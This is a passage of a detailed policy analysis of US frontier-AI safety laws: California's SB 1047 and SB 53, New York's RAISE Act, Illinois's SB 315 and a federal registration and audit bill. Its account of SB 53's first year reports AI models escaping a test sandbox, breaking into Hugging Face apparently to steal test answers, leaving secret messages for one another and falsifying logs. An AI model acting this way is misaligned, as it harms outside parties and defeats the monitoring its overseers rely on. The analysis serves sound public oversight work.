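The fines alone would not worry a large company. A year without a filing would cost $365,000 in New York and $3.65 million under the federal bill, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in the larger amount within two hours. Court orders and larger penalties matter more. The FRONTIER Act lets the Attorney General seek a court order enforcing any part of section 4, which includes registration. New York's attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required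 document and up to $3 million for later ones. A disclosure statement appears to be such a document.

### Why a complete filing is not a license

The rule that nobody may operate without a current filing is a registration requirement rather than a license. Nothing in section 4(k) allows the Under Secretary to decide whether a developer is competent, careful or honest before accepting its statement, or to cancel the filing because a model turns out to be dangerous. For a company that refuses to file, however, the rule has much the same effect as a license requirement.

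Under the same bill, the Under Secretary could license an auditor only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license on grounds listed in the bill, such as a misleading plan.

An agency could still try to turn a filing requirement into a license. New York's law leaves more room for this than the federal list does, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could demand proof that a company's safety measures worked and treat weak proof as an incomplete filing, which would in effect be licensing. A developer would have a good argument in court that the legislature never gave the office this power, because the law lets the office ask for more information, including copies of safety frameworks, but sets no standard for rejecting a developer.

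### What a register provides

The FRONTIER Act would require a public list of registered developers, as New York's law does. A journalist or rival who knows that a company has trained a frontier model could check whether the company is listed, though an unlisted company may simply fall below the size thresholds.

A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, so an investor could not avoid being named by selling just before the filing. If the company or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, it must name only owners of 50 percent or more, and many public companies have none. Securities law partly fills this gap, because it already requires most investors with more than 5 percent of a public company's voting shares to disclose them. Both texts keep the contact details off the public list, but neither makes clear whether the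 owners' names would appear on it.

The law's funding may be its most useful part, because the office administering it would not need to compete with schools and roads for money every year. New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will divide the full cost of administering the law among the large developers. The law calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether to divide the cost equally or by revenue. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies shared it equally, each would pay $1 million.

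The federal fee would cover only the registration system, which should be cheap to run with so few companies registered. The Under Secretary's larger jobs, such as reviewing incident reports and licensing auditors, would need other funding. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists New York's law among those the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. If the Act also displaced New York's fee, the largest developers would stop paying for a state supervisor, and the federal fee would not replace that funding.

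Neither register would record a company's planned training runs, the first item Biden's order required companies to report. A federal official could look up a developer's owners and contact details, but would not learn from the filing that the company was about to start a run ten times larger than its last.

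## California from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take specified precautions before training a frontier model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own precautions. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, Newsom's administration proposed reviving much of SB 1047.

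### SB 1047

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have set duties for developers and let the Attorney General sue those who neglected them, but it would not have required the state's permission to train or release a model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of SB 53, before training a model a developer would have had to adopt a safety plan, protect the model from intruders and be able to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would also have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives mass death and crippled public infrastructure as examples of such harm.

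SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer could have released a model without an agency's approval, but would have had to guess how a court might later judge the risk.

Each year the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. The public would have seen redacted records, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full versions. A new Board of Frontier Models would have worked with the state's Government Operations Agency on guidance and auditing standards. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

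A developer whose model caused a death, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For the $140 million training run estimated earlier, the maximum penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million. The Attorney General could also have sought a court order or punitive damages.

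OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical". Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### The veto and the working group

In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected most to regulating models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the most expensive ones "could give the public a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for ignoring how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

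Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that smaller models can also be dangerous, has some force, but it is a reason to cover more models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold and exempts more developers from its main duties. His second objection, that the bill ignored where a model is deployed, suits software that screens job applicants better than a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the danger there comes from what the model can do for anyone who obtains it.

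Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not rule out the state acting alone. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, and he commissioned a group of experts to provide it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June.

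The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that companies know the most about their models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and have a way to check it. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The group recommended that developers be required to report serious incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. It also recommended independent evaluation of safety practices, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks company policy but no law.

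The group warned against thresholds based on a company's general size, which misclassify firms like the lab with no revenue and the conglomerate in the earlier table. Trade associations quoted this warning to Wiener when he added a revenue test to SB 53, which was meant to put the group's recommendations into law.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding disclosure rules drawn from the group's report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

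The central duty is to write a frontier AI framework. The enacted statute lists ten subjects the framework must address. They include how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must describe its approach to each subject, but the statute sets no minimum standard for any of them.

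| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write it, publish it and comply with it; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report, due by the release of a new or substantially modified model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
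| Risk from internal use | No duty | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the same office within 15 days of discovery; tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Also none about whether it follows its framework |
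| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against, or gag contracts for, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents; yearly or posted notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting |
| Penalty | None for breaking the disclosure and reporting duties | Up to $1 million per violation, in a lawsuit that only the Attorney General may bring |

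SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with no revenue must report a critical safety incident but faces no fine under the law if it fails to. Employees of smaller developers can still sue under the whistleblower rules and recover attorney's fees. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

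A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

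A foreign government could therefore copy the weights of the best model in California, and the developer would not have to report it until someone got hurt. Waiting for an injury makes little sense because nobody can take back stolen weights.

CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot obtain incident reports through a records request, and that legislators may see only redacted versions. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary that names no companies.

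The summaries of internal risk are the closest SB 53 comes to continuing supervision. But the company writes them and chooses what to include, and the statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect a company, question its engineers or order it to change anything. Federal Reserve examiners, by contrast, can enter a bank and don't have to rely on what it chooses to tell them.

### What legislators took out

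When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53 in July 2025, the bill was much stronger than it later became. By the committee's second analysis, in September, Wiener had accepted many amendments to satisfy opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

| Provision | Summer 2025 drafts | As enacted |
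|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on a department's advice |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Stolen weights | Always reportable | Only after death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or financial damage | Only after death or bodily injury |
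| Help with a cyberattack | Counted as a dangerous capability | Only attacks a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Removing the audits weakened SB 53 more than any other change, because they would have given the state a regular way to find out whether companies were following their frameworks. Without them, the state must mostly trust companies to do so. The committee had set the audits to begin in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, so even the stronger version would have left companies unaudited for more than four years.

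The amendments on contractors and cyberattacks also matter. Developers often hire outsiders to attack their models before release, and these testers may be the first to learn of a danger. Even among employees, the special protections cover only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes this limit. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage is exercising human oversight, so the attack might not count as a catastrophic risk.

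Some changes made the bill stricter for the companies. Wiener lowered the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The enacted text also requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework, whereas the July analysis described a duty to write, implement and publish one.

Anthropic supported the final bill and told the committee that without it, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programs. Three trade groups thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to fix mistakes before any penalty. That amount seems unlikely to worry a company with billions in revenue, though the company could lose much more money through lawsuits and lost customers if a court found that it had lied about safety.

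### The first year

Several of the largest developers had frameworks before SB 53 required them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's letter to the committee mentioned similar policies at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SB 53 requires companies to post their frameworks on their websites but not to file them with the state, so the state has no register to check for missing ones. In August 2026 the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

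How much detail a framework needs is also unsettled. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, still listed this question among the choices California had to make.

The first public complaint came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that the rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

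OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

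OpenAI may have been right about what its rules meant. But a company that writes its own rules also interprets them first, and SB 53 provides no official who could have settled the question before OpenAI released the model.

The law's more serious test came in July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with their safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting that environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its own test had caused it.

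An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the definition of a reportable incident. The clause on deception is harder to rule out. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the models had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that the statute excludes tests like OpenAI's, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. The state's position makes sense only if the episode did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk". That is an odd conclusion about models that had just attacked another company unprompted.

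OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under the July 2025 draft, because that version covered loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, and deception whether or not it increased risk. The amendments that narrowed this definition determined whether the law covered the first big incident, which came less than a year after Newsom signed the bill.

The public's information came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI let in on its own terms. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed intrusions by their own models, which SB 53 did not require them to report either.

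Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill might have helped, mainly through its yearly audits, which could have revealed that OpenAI was testing dangerous models with weak monitoring. The shutdown requirement would have mattered less, because OpenAI could presumably have switched off a test on its own computers but understood what was happening too late.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, after the hack, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards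 and monitoring.

The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53 and covers conduct that harms the community at large. Bonta can win on it without showing that OpenAI broke its framework. The allegation that OpenAI misled people overlaps with SB 53's ban on false statements, but the fine for breaking that ban is modest.

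### Binding promises or self-written rules

Supporters of SB 53 see it as turning companies' safety promises into law. Before 2026, a company could publish a safety policy and ignore it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones the public can monitor and the state can enforce. If the Midas Project had filed its complaint a few weeks earlier, the complaint would have had no legal basis in California's AI law.

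They also defend the absence of fixed standards. There is no agreed way to test for dangerous behavior, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure gives legislators the information to write better rules later. Rigid technical requirements adopted in 2025 might well have become outdated. Singer and colleagues make the same argument at greater length, though one of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose approach they defend and has since joined Anthropic.

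Critics say that a company can satisfy SB 53 by promising very little. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law lets developers adopt any plan they choose and change it as needed, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

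The law may reward vagueness. A company can be fined if it promises to pause training when a model passes a specific test and then continues, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures." The text also seems to allow a company to relax its framework, release a model the next day that the old version would have blocked, and wait up to 30 days to publish the change.

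By July 2026, according to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition could explain this just as well as SB 53. Making promises enforceable did not stop companies from making weaker ones, though Anthropic had said the bill would help prevent this.

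The critics have the stronger argument so far, mostly because of the missing audits. Letting companies design their own precautions is defensible while the science is young, but only if outsiders can check whether the precautions exist and work. Singer and colleagues concede part of this, as they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

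Newsom moved in the same direction after the hack, ordering state agencies on September 18, 2026, to develop AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the resulting recommendations. The state would set baseline standards in place of the companies, require independent testing from training through release, and widen incident reporting. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models.

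Some of the recommendations go beyond SB 1047. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models. The other recommendations are still advice, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

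## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois both copied most of SB 53, and each added a provision that California's legislature had left out or removed. New York created an office within its financial regulator that can write rules for frontier developers. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though the Illinois audits begin a year later.

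### Three texts of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, and the bill had more in common with SB 1047. The RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the definition as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the developer caused or materially enabled. As under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the Attorney General could have sued over a bad judgment.

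Legislators had already softened the bill before they passed it. The New York State Senate's text as introduced referred to audit reports and had a section on employee rights, but the June text had neither. Most frontier AI frameworks protect whistleblowers, as CSIS notes, but New York's law does not.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to replace it. New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promised amendment early the next year, called a chapter amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On the day she signed, the sponsor's office said in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*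 (2025) that the deal would add to California's model a new office, fees to pay for it, 72-hour incident reports and a higher penalty for repeat violations. Hochul signed the replacement, which repealed the June text entirely, on March 27, 2026.

| Feature | Passed by the legislature, June 2025 | Signed with an agreed rewrite, December 19, 2025 | As amended, March 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Still in the signed text; the rewrite dropped it | No |
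| Outside audits | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | Same in the signed text; the rewrite cut it to $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcing body | Attorney General | Attorney General in the signed text; the rewrite added an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General sues; the office makes rules, registers developers and fines those that don't file |

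Hochul had a point, since developers would have had to guess how much risk was unreasonable. But the duty that replaced the ban, to follow a framework the company wrote itself, is no more precise. A company that followed a weak safety plan could still have broken the law under the June text by releasing a dangerous model, but probably not under the final text.

Both maximum penalties fell by 90 percent. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) reported that the June text would also have let the Attorney General seek a court order. The final law's section on violations provides only for monetary penalties, but the law leaves other state laws intact, and the Attorney General might obtain an order under one of those.

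The final law also gives the state less access to companies' safety plans than the original bill would have. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill would have let the public see a redacted plan and the Attorney General read all of it. Under the final law, a developer that removes trade secrets or security details from a published document must keep the full version for five years, but no official has an express right to read it.

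Hochul could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did SB 1047, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order gave her some political justification for doing so. The order threatened states that regulate AI with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* described the bill as the first major state AI legislation to pass despite the order.

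### What New York has that California lacks

The final law's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and it has the same size test. The two laws differ in who receives the information, how quickly, and what else that body may then request.

Developers will report to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California they report to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for fires and earthquakes. The Department of Financial Services has long experience handling confidential information from large companies, and its cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to report serious intrusions within 72 hours.

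The RAISE Act sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, while California allows 15 days. The period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could postpone its report by leaving an internal investigation unfinished. As in California, developers must report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury within 24 hours.

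A report can be brief, but it must give the event's date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public may also file reports. The New York State Senate's text requires the office to review every report from a developer but lets it ignore those from the public. The office must consider forwarding reports to the Attorney General and may share them with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using financial regulators' existing platform to pass reports securely to other states.

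New York copied California's list of reportable incidents, including its weaknesses. California officials decided that the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was not reportable. New York officials applying the same wording would probably have reached the same conclusion, and OpenAI would have had no 72-hour deadline.

New York's office has more say over the summaries of risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer asks for a different schedule, and in New York the office must agree to the change. This gives the office a little leverage, because a company that wants to report only once a year has to explain why.

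The office's most valuable power is rulemaking. It may adopt any regulations needed to implement the law and consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The law's examples are information about what happened after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of developers' frameworks, which California only requires them to post online.

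### Preparations for January 2027

Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026) in Newsday, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state calls the office DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

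DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, will lead it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that the unit was still hiring. DIGIT will collect the filings and incident reports, and James's lawyers will bring the lawsuits. As in California, they can seek penalties only from large developers.

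James's office also publicized an online portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the employee protections that legislators took out of the bill, but it can't stop an employer from firing someone.

On the day registration opened, Hochul announced a state center for testing AI. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the center will test frontier systems independently, conduct research and train safety experts. *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (CBS News, 2026) adds that researchers will study whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them. The center could give DIGIT the technical advice that a financial regulator lacks. But nothing in the RAISE Act requires developers to hand over their models,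 so the center will need a developer's consent to test its unreleased models.

### A bank supervisor or a mailbox

Some of the law's wording makes DIGIT look stronger than it is. Large developers "shall be assessed" means that they are billed for a share of the office's costs, though it sounds like an inspection. DIGIT's powers are easier to judge when compared with those of California's office and those of the Federal Reserve over a designated financial firm.

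| Power | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's DIGIT | Federal Reserve, over a designated firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive confidential reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require new kinds of reports | No general power | Yes, by regulation | Yes |
| Send in examiners | No | No | Yes |
| Demand reports under oath | No | No | Yes |
| Set safety standards | No | No express power | Yes |
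| Impose fines | No | Only over registration and fees | Yes |
| Order a company to change or stop | No | No | Yes, after certain findings |

DIGIT mainly collects reports from developers. The Department of Financial Services sends examiners into banks under banking laws, but the RAISE Act, which is part of the state's General Business Law, gives it no such power over AI developers. If a quarterly summary alarmed DIGIT's staff, they could ask the company to explain, write a rule requiring more detail from all covered developers, or pass the summary to the Attorney General. They could not inspect the company's laboratory or delay a release.

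The office can, however, decide what companies must submit to it. A rule could require reports of near misses, which would cover an event like the Hugging Face attack even though nobody was hurt. Another could specify how much detail a framework needs, which would help address the complaint that companies can satisfy SB 53 with vague promises.

A rule giving examiners access to developers would be much harder to defend. The rulemaking section covers reporting and publication, and a developer would argue that legislators considered audits and left them out. Even a rule on reporting near misses might draw a lawsuit. Under the law, the office "may consider" additional requirements, and a company could argue that this does not let the office impose them. That reading seems strained, since the same section authorizes the office to adopt regulations, but a cautious office might still avoid the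 risk of litigation.

The law's own Senate sponsor now wants more. At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes several changes:

- Examiners licensed by the state would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.
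- Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and within 72 hours on a significant increase in a model's risk.
- DIGIT could limit the computing that a developer uses for training or automated research, where that was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activity.

The bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whatever their revenue, including those that sell nothing. These powers would make DIGIT much more like a bank supervisor. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that much of what officials know about AI risks comes from what companies volunteer and from employees who speak up, sometimes losing their careers for it. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end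 of 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found it very similar in scope and substance to the California and New York laws, except for its audit requirement. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same definition of a foundation model as those laws. It differs slightly in that giving a model to outsiders mainly for research does not count as deploying it, whereas New York's exception mentions only development and evaluation. A university team could therefore study an unreleased model without the developer first having to publish a transparency report.

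| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
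| Protections for employees who report risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois took its penalties and 72-hour deadline from New York but followed California in sending the reports to an emergency agency. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), incident reports go to that agency and the Attorney General, while summaries of internal risk go only to the agency. Sending incident reports straight to the Attorney General improves on New York's arrangement because the official who can sue does not have to wait for another office to pass them on.

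Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists two other distinctive features: stronger duties for companies to handle reports from their own employees, and a ban on local AI regulation, which would prevent Chicago, for example, from passing a stricter ordinance.

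### What the Illinois audit would check

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. California's SB 53 had a similar requirement, due to start two years later than Illinois's, before legislators cut it.

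A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, and the law does not let the auditor demand a better one. If a framework promises that engineers will monitor every test of a model's hacking ability, for example, an auditor could ask for the monitoring logs and find out whether anyone was watching. That would be useful in a case like OpenAI's. But a company whose framework never promised monitoring might pass the audit without doing any.

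The audits also happen only once a year, and a developer may release several models between them, so auditors will often be examining decisions that are months old. For instance, an audit could have settled the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over what OpenAI's framework required, but probably not before OpenAI released the model. Audits would do more to discourage companies from ignoring their frameworks than to prevent a particular release.

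Legislators made several late changes after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency raised concerns. They clarified who is qualified to audit and what an audit should include, added protections for companies' proprietary information, and moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028.

The extra year may not be enough. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Financial auditors have accounting standards, professional exams and regulators, built up over decades. A frontier AI auditor needs to understand both model evaluation and corporate compliance, and most people who understand model evaluation work for the companies or hope to. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

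Still, the objection is a better argument for building the profession than for dropping the audits, because few people will train as auditors if no client has to pay for an audit. California may help increase the supply of auditors. The laws on independent assessors that Newsom signed in September 2026 also set up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An Illinois developer could start its search there, although California does not require any frontier developer to hire from the registry.

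### How the state laws combine

A company that operates in all three states must meet the strictest version of each requirement. For example, it gains little from California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident if it must report the same incident to New York within 72 hours. The Illinois audit will probably examine the same framework that the company publishes in California and New York, because the company has little reason to write a separate one for each state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (Dougherty, 2026), which is too much for a large developer to abandon over an audit.

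No state has all the useful parts, however. The New York officials who can write rules will not automatically see the Illinois audits, and the Illinois agency has no rulemaking office to send its findings to. New York could fix part of this without new legislation by requiring developers to file a copy of each Illinois audit with DIGIT, which seems well within DIGIT's power to ask for more reports.

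## Licensed auditors for the very largest developers

The Illinois audits will check whether a company keeps its own promises. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar check nationwide and add a more demanding one for the very largest developers. At least every six months, a federally licensed private auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. This is closer to bank supervision than any earlier federal bill aimed at frontier models, although private firms would do most of the supervising.

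### From the June draft to H.R. 9925

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with four other supporters, two from each party. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would have required audits of the largest labs twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development.

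*GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that the draft already defined both an independent verification organization (IVO), or licensed auditor, and the test it would apply, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

On July 23 the same six members introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on LessWrong, the new bill shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, gave Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) the job of reporting every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI industry, and dropped the draft's whistleblower provisions.

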